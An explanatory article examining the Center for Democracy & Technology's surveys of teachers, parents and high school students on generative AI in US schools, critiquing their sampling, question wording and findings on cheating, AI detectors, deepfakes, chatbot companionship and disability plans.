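# The Center for Democracy &amp; Technology's surveys on generative AI in US schools

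## What are these surveys, and how are they carried out?

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonprofit, founded in 1994 and based in Washington, D.C., that campaigns for privacy and civil rights in digital life. It has polled American teachers and parents about the technology schools use since 2020, and high school students since 2021. The early polls mainly covered student privacy and student activity monitoring software, which tracks what students do online. In the summer of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT reached classrooms, CDT added questions about generative AI, systems that produce text or images on request.

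CDT's Equity in Civic Technology Project runs the polls. Elizabeth Laird, who directs the project, and Maddy Dwyer wrote all four of its survey reports on AI in the classroom, three of them with a third author. The project also lobbies. The press release for the latest results, Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools...*, promoted a letter in which nine organizations asked the US Department of Education to apply its principles for responsible AI use to its grants and research programs. The people who choose the survey questions therefore also advocate on the issues they ask about, which is common in this kind of research.

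None of the four reports names a funder in its note on methods, so it is unclear who pays for the surveys. The Packard Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* page lists general-support grants to CDT of $750,000 in 2023 and $1.2 million in 2025, but does not link either grant to the surveys.

### The four reports

CDT published its first figures on generative AI in *Off Task* (Laird, Dwyer and Grant-Chapman, 2023), which is mostly about web filters and monitoring software and ends with a short chapter on AI. Its cover is dated September 2023, though some later citations give 2024. *Up in the Air* (Dwyer and Laird, 2024) followed six months later with a smaller poll, of teachers only, about AI policies, detection software and discipline. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) returned to the full poll of teachers, parents and students. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de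 la Vallee, 2025) was the first report on the full poll to focus mainly on AI. It covers CDT's eighth poll of teachers, seventh of parents and fifth of students.

| Report | Published | School year covered | Fieldwork | Students | Teachers | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Off Task* | September 2023 | 2022–23 | June–August 2023 | 1,029 | 1,005 | 1,018 |
| *Up in the Air* | March 2024 | 2023–24 | November–December 2023 | none | 460 | none |
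| *Out of Step* | January 2025 | 2023–24 | June–August 2024 | 1,316 | 1,006 | 1,028 |
| *Hand in Hand* | October 2025 | 2024–25 | June–August 2025 | 1,030 | 806 | 1,018 |

CDT also published *In Deep Trouble* in September 2024, on sexual harassment through technology, including deepfakes. CDT had not published a 2026 edition of the main survey by early December 2026, so the latest answers are from the summer of 2025 and cover a school year that ended about 18 months ago.

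The polls cover students in grades 9 to 12 and teachers and parents of students in grades 6 to 12, so all information about middle schoolers comes from adults. In the summer polls, respondents look back on the school year that has just ended.

### How CDT finds its respondents

All the polls run online. In the 2025 and earlier editions, CDT set quotas so that each group would match its counterpart in the national population, then weighted the answers where it didn't. CDT calls the result "nationally representative," a phrase it uses for two quite different kinds of survey.

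In a probability sample, the pollster starts from something close to a full list of the population, such as home addresses or school rosters, and draws from it at random. Everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, so the pollster can calculate how far the sample's result is likely to be from the true figure for the population. For 1,030 randomly chosen students and a result of 50%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way.

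In a quota sample, the pollster sets a target number of respondents for each group and stops admitting people from a group once it reaches its target. If a quarter of all high school students live in rural areas, a pollster who wants 1,000 students admits 250 rural ones. Weighting then corrects for any remaining mismatch. If a group should make up 10% of the sample but makes up only 8%, each of its members counts as 1.25 people. The finished sample resembles the country on the traits the pollster chose, but it may not on others, such as how much time people spend online, which is a concern for an online survey about technology.

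aiEDU, in its *K-12 AI Research Atlas* (2026), a catalog of 360 studies of AI in schools, warns that surveys without random selection show "direction and pattern but no reliable margin of error." They are also the norm in this field: the catalog holds 186 of them against 81 probability surveys. CDT nevertheless marks differences as statistically significant at the 95% level in its slides, a calculation that borrows the mathematics of random sampling.

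CDT's reports don't say where the respondents come from. *Up in the Air* says that a firm called Edge Research did the fieldwork, and the other three reports don't say who did it. For another survey, of parents, published by the education advocacy group 50CAN (2024), Edge Research recruited from national opt-in consumer panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. Respondents gave their demographic details at the start, and the firm had set quotas for gender, race and other characteristics. CDT may well recruit in the same way.

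In 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) recruited extra Black students and extra LGBTQ+ students so that it could analyze each group separately, then weighted them back down to their share of the student population, according to the slides for *Out of Step* (2025). The teacher samples also include many licensed special education teachers (378 of 1,006 in 2024 and 275 of 806 in 2025). CDT does not explain in its reports whether it sought them out.

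### What counts as using AI

The most quoted figures from *Hand in Hand* are that 85% of teachers and 86% of students have used AI. The two figures come from different questions, so they don't measure the same thing.

CDT gave teachers a list of ten ways to use AI in a classroom and asked whether each "was used in your class" during the school year. Teachers who ticked at least one item make up the 85%, so a single use during the year is enough, but personal use does not count. The most common use was developing curriculum and content, which 69% of teachers reported, followed by student engagement at 50%. The list also includes grading, adaptive testing, remote proctoring (software that watches students during exams), and help with IEPs and 504 plans, the formal plans that give students with disabilities special instruction or accommodations. Some items describe technology that schools had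 before ChatGPT. In the previous year's poll, 69% of teachers had already said that their school used adaptive learning software, which picks a student's next exercise based on how the last ones went. In addition, 24% of teachers said that a tool they were already using had added AI automatically.

The 86% figure for students covers AI use for any purpose. 73% of students had used AI for personal reasons and 50% for school, so 36% had used it only outside their schoolwork and 13% only for school. CDT's press release gives the 86% and the 50% in the same sentence. But Mote (2026), in *The Future of K12 Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, written testimony for a US Senate subcommittee, cites CDT for the claim that 86% of students are "actively utilizing generative artificial intelligence in their schoolwork." The figure for schoolwork is 50%, and it doesn't measure how active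 the use was.

Set side by side, the summer polls give this picture:

| Share who report it | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: any use | 58% | 70% | 86% |
| Students: personal use | 45% | 60% | 73% |
| Students: school use | 23% | 36% | 50% |
| Teachers: any use (different question in 2024–25) | 51% | 67% | 85% |

The student rows are the more trustworthy ones. School use more than doubled in two years, and the rise is steady enough that small changes in wording are unlikely to account for it. (There may have been some. In 2024 the question was whether students had "ever used" ChatGPT or another generative AI platform, whereas the 2025 press release ties the 86% to the past school year.)

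The figures for teachers' AI use, 67% in 2024 and 85% a year later, are not directly comparable because CDT changed the question. In 2024 it asked teachers whether they had used ChatGPT or another generative AI platform, for school or for personal use, and only 46% reported a school use. The next year's question covered all kinds of AI, listed ten classroom uses individually, and left out personal use. People recall more when given a list. Teachers' use very probably grew between the two polls, but these figures can't show by how much.

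Answers also depend on who is asked. In 2024, 70% of high school students said they had used generative AI, but only 46% of parents of high school students believed their child had.

### What teachers say about school policy

CDT has also asked teachers each summer how their school treats AI. The share who said it is generally permitted rose from 31% for 2022–23 to 36% for 2023–24 and 46% for 2024–25. The share who reported a general ban was 32% in each of the first two years, then fell to about a quarter. About another quarter said in 2025 that their school had no policy. The share who were unsure of the rules fell from 16% in the first year to 6% in the third.

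The Center for Democracy & Technology's slides for 2024 show that "generally permitted" combines two answers. Of the 36% in this category, 29 points came from teachers whose school permits AI but lets them forbid it on particular assignments, and only 7 from teachers who may not forbid it. The 32% under "generally banned" consists of 18 points from teachers who can lift the ban for an assignment and 14 from teachers whose school allows no exceptions. So nearly half of all teachers (47%) worked under a rule that left the decision partly to them, and CDT puts them in different categories depending on whether their school permits or bans AI by default. A rise in "permitted" can therefore mean that schools changed the default while teachers went on deciding much as before.

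One poll, from November and December 2023, does not fit the others. In it, Dwyer and Laird found that 60% of teachers said their school permitted generative AI, but the following summer's poll put the figure for the same school year (2023–24) at 36%. Chance cannot explain a 24-point gap between samples of 460 and 1,006. Wording might explain part of it, because *Up in the Air* describes its category as permission "subject to some conditions or limits," which teachers could have chosen if their school bans AI but allows exceptions. Adding the 18% of teachers in that group to the summer figure gives 54%. But the winter teachers were also more likely to report having a policy of either kind (85% against 68%) and to have used generative AI themselves (83% against 67%), which suggests that the winter poll reached teachers who were more engaged with AI.

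*Hand in Hand* sensibly leaves the winter poll out of its trend line, as do CDT's slides for 2024, which compare only summer with summer. The direction of the trend looks sound, but two CDT polls of "nationally representative" samples of teachers, taken about half a year apart, can differ by far more than the usual margin of error.

### The school-use tiers

Most of the newsworthy findings in *Hand in Hand* come from comparing people who report many uses of AI in school with people who report few. Laird and colleagues counted the different AI uses that each respondent reported and sorted teachers and students into three tiers by that count.

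| Tier | Teachers: uses reported | Teachers in tier | Students: uses reported | Students in tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0–2 | 259 (32%) | 0–1 | 338 (32%) |
| Some | 3–6 | 321 (40%) | 2–3 | 355 (34%) |
| Many | 7–10 | 226 (29%) | 4–6 | 337 (33%) |

CDT uses a separate scale for parents, based on how often they themselves have "back-and-forth conversations" with AI. By this it means typed exchanges with an interactive system, usually a chatbot. Among parents, 46% never have these conversations, 23% have them up to a few times a month, and 30% have them at least once a week.

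The tiers measure how many kinds of use teachers reported, not how much they used AI. A teacher who plans every lesson of the year with a chatbot but does nothing else with AI is in the lowest tier, while one who tried seven different things once each is in the highest. The lowest tier also includes teachers who used no AI at all. They make up close to half of it, since 15% of teachers ticked nothing.

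*Hand in Hand* labels the student groups in its charts by school, as in "Students whose school uses AI for many reasons." The notes beneath the charts are more exact and refer to students who "report many uses of AI in their classes." CDT did not count the AI systems in any school. It also surveyed teachers and students in separate samples and did not try to match students with teachers in the same building. Two students at the same school can fall into different tiers because they have different teachers, or because one notices AI more readily than the other. The tiers are also fairly small, at 226 to 355 people each. Even with perfect random sampling, a percentage from a group that size could be off by plus or minus five to seven points. A modest gap between neighboring tiers may therefore be due to chance, but a gap of 30 points or more, which *Hand in Hand* reports for some risks, is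 too large for chance to explain.

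## What did the surveys find about cheating, AI detection and discipline?

Before CDT sorted people into tiers, most of its questions about AI in the classroom were about cheating and how schools responded to it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the first answers, which Laird and colleagues published in *Off Task*, cover little more than half a school year after its release.

### Suspicion in the first year

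Some of the personal uses that students reported in that first year were serious: 29% had used generative AI to deal with anxiety or mental health issues, 22% for problems with friends and 16% for problems in the family. (*Off Task* does not make clear whether these are shares of all students or only of those who had used AI.)

Among students with any experience of generative AI, 19% had used it to write a paper that they handed in. Since 58% of students had such experience, this is about 11% of all high school students.

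The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Survey Research on Teacher Experiences* (2024) found that 90% of teachers thought their students had used generative AI for school, including the 24% of teachers who answered "probably." CDT then gave the 905 teachers who thought so a list of uses and asked which ones their students had tried, and 40% chose writing a complete paper and submitting it. In a separate question, 62% of all teachers agreed that generative AI had made them "more distrustful of whether my students' work is actually theirs."

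CDT compared the teachers' 40% with the students' 19%. In *Off Task*, Laird and colleagues wrote only that perception might not match reality. Three months later, CDT's brief for schools, *The Shortcomings of Generative AI Detection* (2023), called teachers' perception of widespread cheating "largely unfounded."

Comparing the two figures doesn't show that teachers exaggerate cheating. The 19% is a share of students, while the 40% is the share of teachers who believed that at least one of their students had done it. If 11% of students have handed in an AI-written paper, a class of 25 contains two or three of them on average, and a teacher with five classes has more than a dozen. Some of those papers went to other teachers, and the teacher sample also includes middle schools, where cheating may have been rarer. Even so, it is surprising that 60% of these teachers did not tick the box. To find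 out whether teachers exaggerate, CDT would have to ask them how many of their students they think cheat.

CDT's claims about guidance are better supported. It found that 57% of teachers had received no substantive training on generative AI. Among those who had, only 23% had covered how to detect its use. The figure for how to respond to a suspected violation was 24%. If that is also a share of trained teachers, only about one in ten of all teachers had covered each topic. Students were not much better informed. 44% had received guidance on using generative AI responsibly, and 36% did not know whether their school blocked it.

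CDT asked teachers whether any student at their school had gotten into trouble or faced other negative consequences for using, or being accused of using, generative AI on an assignment. Forty-eight percent said yes, which *Off Task* rounds to half. Several teachers at one school could have been reporting the same case, so the figure doesn't measure the rate of discipline among students.

### The argument about disability

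Laird and colleagues' most serious conclusion was that loose enforcement of unclear rules could fall hardest on students with disabilities, whom civil rights law protects from discrimination by schools. Of students with an IEP or 504 plan, 72% had used generative AI, against 58% of all students. Few students had clear rules to follow, yet schools were disciplining them. Licensed special education teachers were more likely than other teachers to know of a case at their school (58% did), and parents of students with plans reported more discipline than other parents did. In a summary of the report, Laird and colleagues urged the US Department of Education to clarify and enforce the civil rights protections for these students.

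The difference in use looks large. CDT does not give a figure for students without plans, but other survey questions allow an estimate. For example, 71% of students with plans, 56% of those without and 62% overall worried about data privacy, which implies that about 40% of the sample had a plan. On that basis, just under half of students without plans had used generative AI.

But 40% is far more than the share of students who have an IEP or 504 plan nationally. By federal counts, about 15% of public school students have an IEP, and 504 plans add only a few percentage points. The share in the 2025 poll was similarly high, at 38% (394 of 1,030). CDT doesn't explain why, and the students who say in these polls that they have a plan may differ from students with disabilities nationally.

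The surveys give less support to the part about missing guidance. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2023), the slides for *Off Task*, 56% of students with plans said their school had given them guidance on responsible use of generative AI, against 35% of other students. Parents' answers show a similar gap (52% against 32%). Too little guidance therefore can't explain why students with plans would get into more trouble than other students, though it may well get students into trouble.

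Heavier use might by itself account for the extra discipline. Students with plans were about one and a half times as likely as others to have used generative AI, so they would probably get caught more often even if teachers treated everyone alike. Special education teachers were also about one and a half times as likely as other teachers to know of a case (58% against 40%). The similarity between these ratios proves little, because one compares students' use and the other compares the shares of teachers who had heard of at least one incident. The figure for student use (72%) also includes personal use, which does not lead to accusations of cheating on an assignment.

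*Off Task* does not compare discipline rates between students with and without plans who use AI for schoolwork, so it cannot separate the effect of heavier use from that of harsher treatment. It also gives no figures for the parents.

Another weakness of the special education teachers' answers is that CDT asked about students at the school, with or without a disability, so a teacher who said yes may have had any student in mind. These teachers may also have known of more cases because they looked for them: 59% regularly used an AI content detection tool, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, against 19% of other teachers. They also reported more of almost everything. For example, 51% said that their school used facial recognition cameras to check who came in, against 18% of other teachers. What a teacher is licensed to teach has no bearing on whether a school has these cameras,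 so perhaps the special education teachers worked in different schools or were readier to say yes.

When CDT repeated the question in the winter of 2023, the gap in discipline had nearly disappeared: 66% of special education teachers knew of a case, compared with 63% of other teachers. There was also no longer a gap between Title I schools, which get extra funding because they serve many low-income children, and other schools. Dwyer and Laird leave both results out of *Up in the Air*. They base their claim of a "potentially ripe environment for increased disciplinary action" on the earlier 72% and on special education teachers' continued heavier use of detectors (76% against 62%). The winter sample was small, and its answers on school policy showed that it was unusual, so it does not refute the original finding. But neither *Out of Step* nor *Hand in Hand* returns to the comparison.

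A student with dyslexia who relies on AI to get sentences onto the page may break a rule in a way that a formal accommodation could have allowed. Punishing that student exactly like others who break the rule might still be unfair. CDT did not ask in its surveys how often this happens.

### Detectors and discipline after 2023

Four polls contain figures on detection or its consequences. A dash marks a figure that the published reports and slides do not give.

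| Share of teachers | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 | Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly use a detector | 38% | 68% | 39% | 43% |
| AI has made them more distrustful of students' work | 62% | 52% | – | – |
| Know of any negative consequence for a student at their school | 48% | 64% | 58% | – |
| Know of a student who lost credit for an assignment | – | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Know of a student who got detention or a suspension | – | – | 17% | 17% |

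Dwyer and Laird described the jump from 38% to 68% as a sign that teachers were becoming "heavily reliant" on detectors. Other publications repeated the figure, including Syracuse University's *Navigating the Intersection of AI and Academic Integrity*, an interview with an education professor. The following summer's poll, about the same school year, put regular use at 39%.

The apparent surge in teachers' regular use of AI detectors probably never happened. The Center for Democracy & Technology's slides for the winter poll show a mix of subjects that may partly explain the result. Of the 460 teachers polled, 226 taught math and only 89 taught English. The math teachers were also more likely than the English teachers to use a detector regularly (79% against 57%), which is odd because most teachers would want a detector for essays. The mix of subjects can't be the whole explanation, since even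 among history teachers, the lowest group, the figure was 45%.

In the summer polls, teachers' regular use of AI detectors hardly changed in the first two years and then rose by four points, which could be chance. But more teachers have at least tried a detector. In *Hand in Hand*, Laird and colleagues report that the share who had never used one fell from 39% to 29% in a year, and that another 27% had experimented without becoming regular users. The Center for Democracy & Technology also found that, in 2024, 37% of teachers said their school used student activity monitoring to look for AI cheating.

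In the winter poll, 72% of teachers who regularly used a detector knew of a student who had faced consequences, against 48% of those who did not use one. Detectors may lead to more accusations, but it is just as plausible that teachers who run into more cheating go looking for a detector. Dwyer and Laird also report more discipline at schools that ban AI than at schools that permit it (76% against 68%), though they acknowledge in a footnote that this difference is not statistically significant. The difference in trust is larger, with 69% of teachers at schools with a ban distrustful of students' work, against 48% where AI was allowed.

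The share of teachers who knew of any negative consequence rose by ten points from the first summer poll to the second. Some increase was to be expected, because the second poll covered a full year of ChatGPT. After that, the figures leveled off. Lost credit slipped from 38% to 35%, and detention or suspension stayed at 17%. Failing a class and facing an accusation that could not be proved or was wrong were both at 13% in 2024, and each had changed by one point. Laird and colleagues acknowledge that teachers "are not reporting significant increases in negative consequences," even though students' use of AI for school kept growing.

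This may mean schools were becoming more lenient or more careful. But a respondent needed only one case to answer yes, so the number of students punished could have doubled without changing the figures.

Students report unproven accusations of cheating with AI more often than teachers do. In 2024, 20% of students said that they or someone they knew had faced one. Because the question includes people the student knew, the figure does not mean that teachers wrongly accused a fifth of students. The accused students also include both innocent students and students who cheated but whose schools couldn't prove it. The questions about punishment refer to cases where the school had "proven" that a student cheated with AI. If the proof was a detector's score, those cases include some innocent students.

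### How far to trust a detector

AI detectors sometimes flag human writing as AI-generated and miss text that AI wrote. *84% of students use AI for homework* (DeJager, 2026), an article by a school psychology researcher, cites a test of 14 tools in which the worst wrongly flagged half of the human-written texts. The tools missed about 20% of AI-written texts, and 52% after someone had edited them by hand. In another study, detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of writing by nonnative English speakers as AI-generated. Both studies date from 2023, so they don't show how today's detectors perform on text from today's models.

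When most students are honest, they can make up a large share of those flagged by even a fairly good detector. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, and AI wrote 100 of the essays. A detector that catches 80% of AI text flags 80 of those. If it also flags 5% of the 900 human-written essays, it adds 45 honest students, who make up more than a third of the 125 flagged.

Teachers can also misread a detector's score. In NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025), Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, shared a teacher's accusation that included a screenshot from a detector showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI. Taken at face value, that score means she probably had not. NPR reported that the teacher later believed her. Her school district said it does not pay for the software and advises teachers not to rely on it.

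RAND, a research organization, found in 2025 that half of students worried about false accusations of cheating with AI. In CDT's 2024 poll, 43% of parents said they would opt their child out of AI that checks for cheating or plagiarism, and 43% said they would not.

### The teachers' side

In 2025, 71% of teachers agreed that students' use of AI had created an additional burden on them to work out whether a student's work is the student's own, and 66% worried about being able to tell. Teachers in the lowest tier of AI use for school were more likely to agree that there was an added burden (78%) than those in the highest tier (62%).

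Students' answers give some support to teachers' suspicion. In 2025, 53% of students said that they or a friend had used a back-and-forth conversation with AI to get help with homework when the teacher did not allow it. This question also asked about "you or a friend", and help with homework can mean much less than having AI write a whole paper.

Another argument for enforcement is that teachers need to know who wrote an essay to tell what the student still needs to learn. Grading AI-written work is also unfair to classmates who did their own. When DeJager surveyed 303 school staff in Wisconsin, 47% of those who answered the question named the difficulty of assessing learning as a concern. In a nationally representative poll of 545 teachers, reported in NPR's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), a majority worried that AI makes it harder for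 students to learn to think for themselves.

Teachers can investigate suspected AI use without treating a detector's score as proof. They can compare an essay with the student's earlier work, ask the student to explain it, or have students write in class. In 2024, only 30% of teachers had received guidance on comparing work this way. A year later, the three topics teachers most wanted training on included how to detect AI-generated work and how to respond to suspected violations. Only 18% had received training on the first and 15% on the second.

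## What did the 2025 survey link to heavy use of AI in schools?

*Hand in Hand*'s main finding is that heavy use of AI in schools is linked to four risks: data breaches and ransomware attacks, sexual harassment and bullying through technology, AI systems that don't work as intended, and troubling conversations between students and AI. Laird and colleagues grouped teachers and students into school-use tiers by how many kinds of AI use they reported. All four risks were more common in the highest tier than in the lowest.

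| Reported for 2024–25 | Asked of | Few uses | Some uses | Many uses | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School had a large-scale data breach | Teachers | 18% | 23% | 28% | 23% |
| Heard of a deepfake of someone at school | Students | 16% | 31% | 61% | 36% |
| Heard of a deepfake of someone at school | Teachers | 13% | 26% | 45% | 27% |
| Heard of deepfake NCII of someone at school | Students | 6–7% | 6–7% | 21% | 12% |
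| Heard of deepfake NCII of someone at school | Teachers | 4% | 8% | 14% | 8% |
| An AI system failed, was unfair or damaged trust | Teachers | 10% | 22% | 38% | 23% |
| They or a friend talked to AI for companionship, mental health support or escape (range for the three) | Students | 23–27% | 38–42% | 59–63% | 42% each |
| They or a friend talked to AI to have a romantic relationship | Students | 9% | 16% | 32% | 19% |

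### Data breaches

The differences are smallest for data breaches. The five-point gaps between neighboring tiers could be due to chance, but the ten-point gap between the lowest and highest tiers is probably too large for that.

AI use could plausibly contribute to breaches, because every new system that stores student data adds to the privacy and security risk. But CDT didn't ask how the breaches happened or whether they involved an AI tool. Many of the uses on its list, such as drafting a lesson plan, need no student data.

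### Deepfakes

The survey defined a deepfake as a realistic video, photo or recording, made with AI, in which a person seems to say or do something they never did. CDT asked whether respondents had heard of, not necessarily seen, a deepfake of someone associated with their school, who could be a student, teacher or parent. Among students, the gap between the lowest and highest tiers was 45 points, the widest in the table.

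Fewer people had heard of a case of deepfake NCII, which is AI-made sexual or intimate imagery of a real person shared without consent. Among students, 12% knew of a case, and the rate was about the same in the lower two tiers and three times as high in the top one. A whole school can hear about a single incident, so the 12% figure is a poor measure of how many people were victims. More students (26%) had heard of real intimate images being shared without consent.

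The share of students who had heard of a deepfake at their school fell from 40% the previous year to 36%, and the share who had heard of deepfake non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) fell from 15% to 12%. Over the same period, the share of students using AI for school rose from 36% to 50%. Parents were the only group more likely to have heard of a deepfake than the year before (27%, up from 17%).

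Most schools seem poorly prepared for such a case. Only 21% of teachers said their school or district had shared a policy on deepfake NCII, and about 10% had learned in training whom to tell about an incident. Support for victims is growing from a low level, with 27% of teachers saying their school had provided resources, such as help with reporting the incident or getting the images taken down. Among students, 40% had received some guidance on the subject, but only 11% said their school had told them whom to go to.

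### AI systems that go wrong

CDT asked teachers about three problems with AI, either in their own experience or elsewhere at their school. Thirteen percent said a system used in class had failed to work as described, 10% said a system had treated students unfairly, and 10% said one had damaged the school's trust with the community. At least one of these problems was reported by 23% of teachers.

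Part of the rise across tiers, from 10% to 38%, is nearly automatic, because teachers who used AI in more ways had more chances to see it fail. Nearly half the teachers in the lowest tier used no AI in class, so they had little chance to see it fail there, while a teacher with eight uses had many. The answers also don't show how serious the problems were, since a chatbot that botched one quiz counts as much as a grading system that marked down a whole class.

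### Conversations with chatbots

For the fourth risk, students said whether "they or a friend of theirs" had had a back-and-forth conversation with AI for each of ten purposes during the school year. Forty-two percent said yes to using AI "as a friend/companion," and the same share said yes to getting mental health support and to using AI "as a way to escape from real life." Nineteen percent said yes to using it "to have a romantic relationship." Students could answer yes even if only a friend had done these things.

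The survey gave examples to explain some of the purposes. Mental health support was the kind a guidance counselor might give, and escape from real life could mean "pretending to be in a fantasy or virtual world." The second example seems to include a good deal of harmless role-play as well as more worrying behavior.

Schoolwork was still a more common reason to talk to a chatbot. Of those surveyed, 66% said that they or a friend had used one to learn more about a topic beyond what their class covered, and 64% for tutoring or feedback. Fewer reported use for advice about relationships with other people (43%) or help with a medical issue (37%). But the romance figure got much of the attention. CDT's newsletter that month listed NPR, Time and the satirical site The Onion among the outlets that had cited it.

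Laird and colleagues also found that 16% of students said they or someone they knew had used a chatbot so much for personal reasons that it hurt their studies. The share was 10% in the lowest tier, 15% in the middle and 23% in the highest.

Among students who talk to AI for personal reasons, 31% do so on a device, tool or software that their school provides. In its press release, the Center for Democracy & Technology applies the 31% to all students, which is too high. Only 67% of students have had any back-and-forth conversation with AI, so the share of all students can be at most about a fifth. The question also doesn't separate school devices from school software, so the 31% would include a student who opens a public companion app on a school laptop, even if the school never chose or approved the app.

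Schools may be able to see some of these conversations. Eighty-nine percent of teachers said their school monitors students' online activity, and nine in ten of those teachers said this includes activity on school-issued devices.

### Teachers and parents

Half of all students said they feel more distant from their teacher when they use AI in class. Even in the lowest tier, where students report at most one kind of AI use in their classes, 46% agreed, compared with 48% in the middle tier and 56% in the highest. These responses vary less by tier than the four risks do.

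The tiers differ more on whether students would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they don't understand something. Overall, 38% agreed, with 25% in the lowest tier, 38% in the middle and 52% in the highest. The magazine Government Technology reported the highest tier's figures for both questions, 56% and 52%, as if they described all students.

A later report from Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving suggests how chatbots could distance students from teachers. It draws on a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 teachers and principals, and on interviews with young people. In ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026), the report's principal investigator, Beck Tench, said that students now ask chatbots questions they would once have asked a teacher, so teachers know less about what their students understand. Some students also told the researchers that they had held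 back their best work for fear of being falsely accused of using AI. This distance comes from suspicion about AI, so a student could feel it without ever using a chatbot.

In the survey, 38% of students said it was easier to talk to AI than to their parents. Roughly two-thirds of both students and parents agreed that parents have no idea how their children are interacting with AI. CDT has no comparable answers from before chatbots, when many teenagers presumably also found their parents hard to talk to.

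### Students with disabilities

Students with an IEP or 504 plan talk to chatbots more than their classmates do. In 2025, 73% of them had held back-and-forth conversations with AI, compared with 63% of other students, and 50% did so at least once a week, compared with 30% of other students.

They also worried more about AI. Fifty-seven percent said that AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher (compared with 46% of other students), and 39% worried that an AI tool would treat them unfairly (compared with 25%). They were also more likely to worry about the privacy of the data that schools hold on them (60% compared with 42%). Among students generally, those in the highest tier of use were also the most likely to fear unfair treatment.

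The share of licensed special education teachers who used AI to help write the plans rose from 39% in 2023–24 to 57% in 2024–25. About three in ten used it to find trends in a student's progress, and similar shares used it to summarize a plan or choose accommodations. The share who had AI write a plan in full rose from 8% to 15%.

Some of the 18-point rise may come from a change in the question's wording. In 2024, CDT asked about using ChatGPT or another generative AI platform to help develop or inform IEPs. In 2025, it asked about AI of any kind and added 504 plans. The addition of 504 plans is unlikely to explain the increase, because CDT gave part of the sample a version that mentioned only IEPs and got similar results. CDT did not run a similar test for the switch from generative AI to all AI.

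Nearly two-thirds of students with plans, and of parents whose children have them, thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI in this way. CDT's chief executive is more wary. In *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2026), Givens pointed out to a House committee that federal disability law requires a plan designed for the individual child, and that it is doubtful whether a plan written entirely by AI meets this requirement. A teacher who types a student's details into a chatbot may also break federal privacy law, depending on the district's agreement with the company.

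### The benefits in the same survey

Sixty-nine percent of teachers agreed that AI tools give them ways to improve their teaching methods or skills. Fifty-nine percent said AI in class lets students do more work tailored to their individual needs, and 55% said it gives teachers more time to interact directly with students.

The teachers who used AI in the most ways reported the most trouble with it, but they were also the most positive about it on all three measures. Agreement that AI helps them improve their teaching rose from 51% in the lowest tier of use to 76% in the middle and 80% in the highest. For personalized learning, the figures were 37%, 62% and 82%. Half of the teachers in the lowest tier thought AI tools were more of a distraction from learning than a way to enhance it, compared with a third in the highest.

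Like the risks, these benefits are self-reported, and CDT did not measure whether anyone taught or learned better. Teachers who already like AI will also tend to find more uses for it. It is hard to reconcile the 55% of teachers who say they have more time for students with the half of students who feel less connected, although a teacher can save an hour on lesson planning without students noticing.

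About half of parents and half of students thought that teachers who bring AI into the classroom are "not really doing their job." Among parents, 72% wanted the right to opt their child out of AI tools before a class uses them, compared with 43% of teachers. Laird and colleagues think this difference could lead to a backlash.

Access to AI and any benefits it brings is also uneven. Among parents with household incomes of $100,000 or more, 81% said their child had used AI, compared with 58% of those with incomes below $50,000.

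### Training

By the summer of 2025, 48% of teachers had taken part in training from their school or district on using AI in class, and 86% of them found it helpful. Among students, 48% had received information from someone at school about how to use AI, and 87% of them found it helpful.

Teachers' training more often covered how to use AI than what to do when something goes wrong. While 29% of teachers had learned how to use the tools effectively and 22% had learned about general risks such as bias and inaccuracy, only 14% had learned what to do when a tool malfunctions or gives biased results. Only 11% had learned how to respond if a student's use of AI seems to be harming the student's well-being, the lowest figure for any topic on the list. This is the most practical finding in the report, because a school can act on it without knowing whether classroom AI leads students to companion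 chatbots.

Two of the three topics teachers most wanted covered concerned cheating, and the third was how to use AI tools effectively. Well-being was not among them. Parents most wanted to know how the school will protect students' privacy, while students most wanted to know what to do when an AI tool gives wrong or biased answers.

Many teachers still appear to lack training. *Survey*, a November 2026 EdSurge article by Rubin, reported that four in ten teachers had had none. That is somewhat fewer than the roughly half in CDT's earlier poll, but the figures come from different surveys.

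### What CDT asked for, and what followed

CDT did not call on schools to stop using AI. On October 7, 2025, the day before it published *Hand in Hand*, CDT and nine other organizations wrote to Education Secretary Linda McMahon about responsible AI in education. The signatories included the American Library Association and the American Association of School Librarians (Price, 2025, *Report From CDT*), and the advocacy group LGBT Tech (Larkin, 2025, *LGBT Tech Joins CDT Letter on Responsible AI in Education*).

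Their request was modest. In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Education had told schools that they could spend federal grants on AI, and had set out principles for responsible use. The trade publication K-12 Dive summarized these: AI projects should be led by educators, ethical, accessible to people with disabilities, transparent, and in line with federal privacy law. The letter asked the Department to build its own principles into the way it runs grants and research programs. (One signatory, in New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Calling on the Department of Education* (2025), attributed the principles to CDT.)

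Morrisey, an education lawyer, writes in the summary *Stakeholder Groups Urge Caution Regarding AI Use* that the letter acknowledged AI's potential benefits, then used CDT's survey as its evidence, citing findings on students' relationships, data breaches, sexual harassment and bullying.

It is unclear whether the Department acted on the letter. Three months later, on January 14, 2026, Givens repeated the request to the House Committee on Education and Workforce as one of seven recommendations. She also used the survey to support several of the others. She cited the training figures in calling for better AI literacy programs, and the lack of school policies on deepfake NCII in calling for Congress to encourage such policies. She cited the finding that half of parents and students think a teacher who uses AI isn't doing the job properly as a reason to involve families in decisions about AI.

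To address data breaches, Givens asked the government to restore funding for a center that helped schools and local governments defend themselves against cyberattacks, and to keep enough technical staff at the Education Department. The administration had ended the center's funding and closed the Department's Office of Educational Technology while promoting AI in the classroom. The survey's comparison of schools by level of AI use is only part of the case for these requests, because schools hold sensitive data and face attacks whether or not they use AI.

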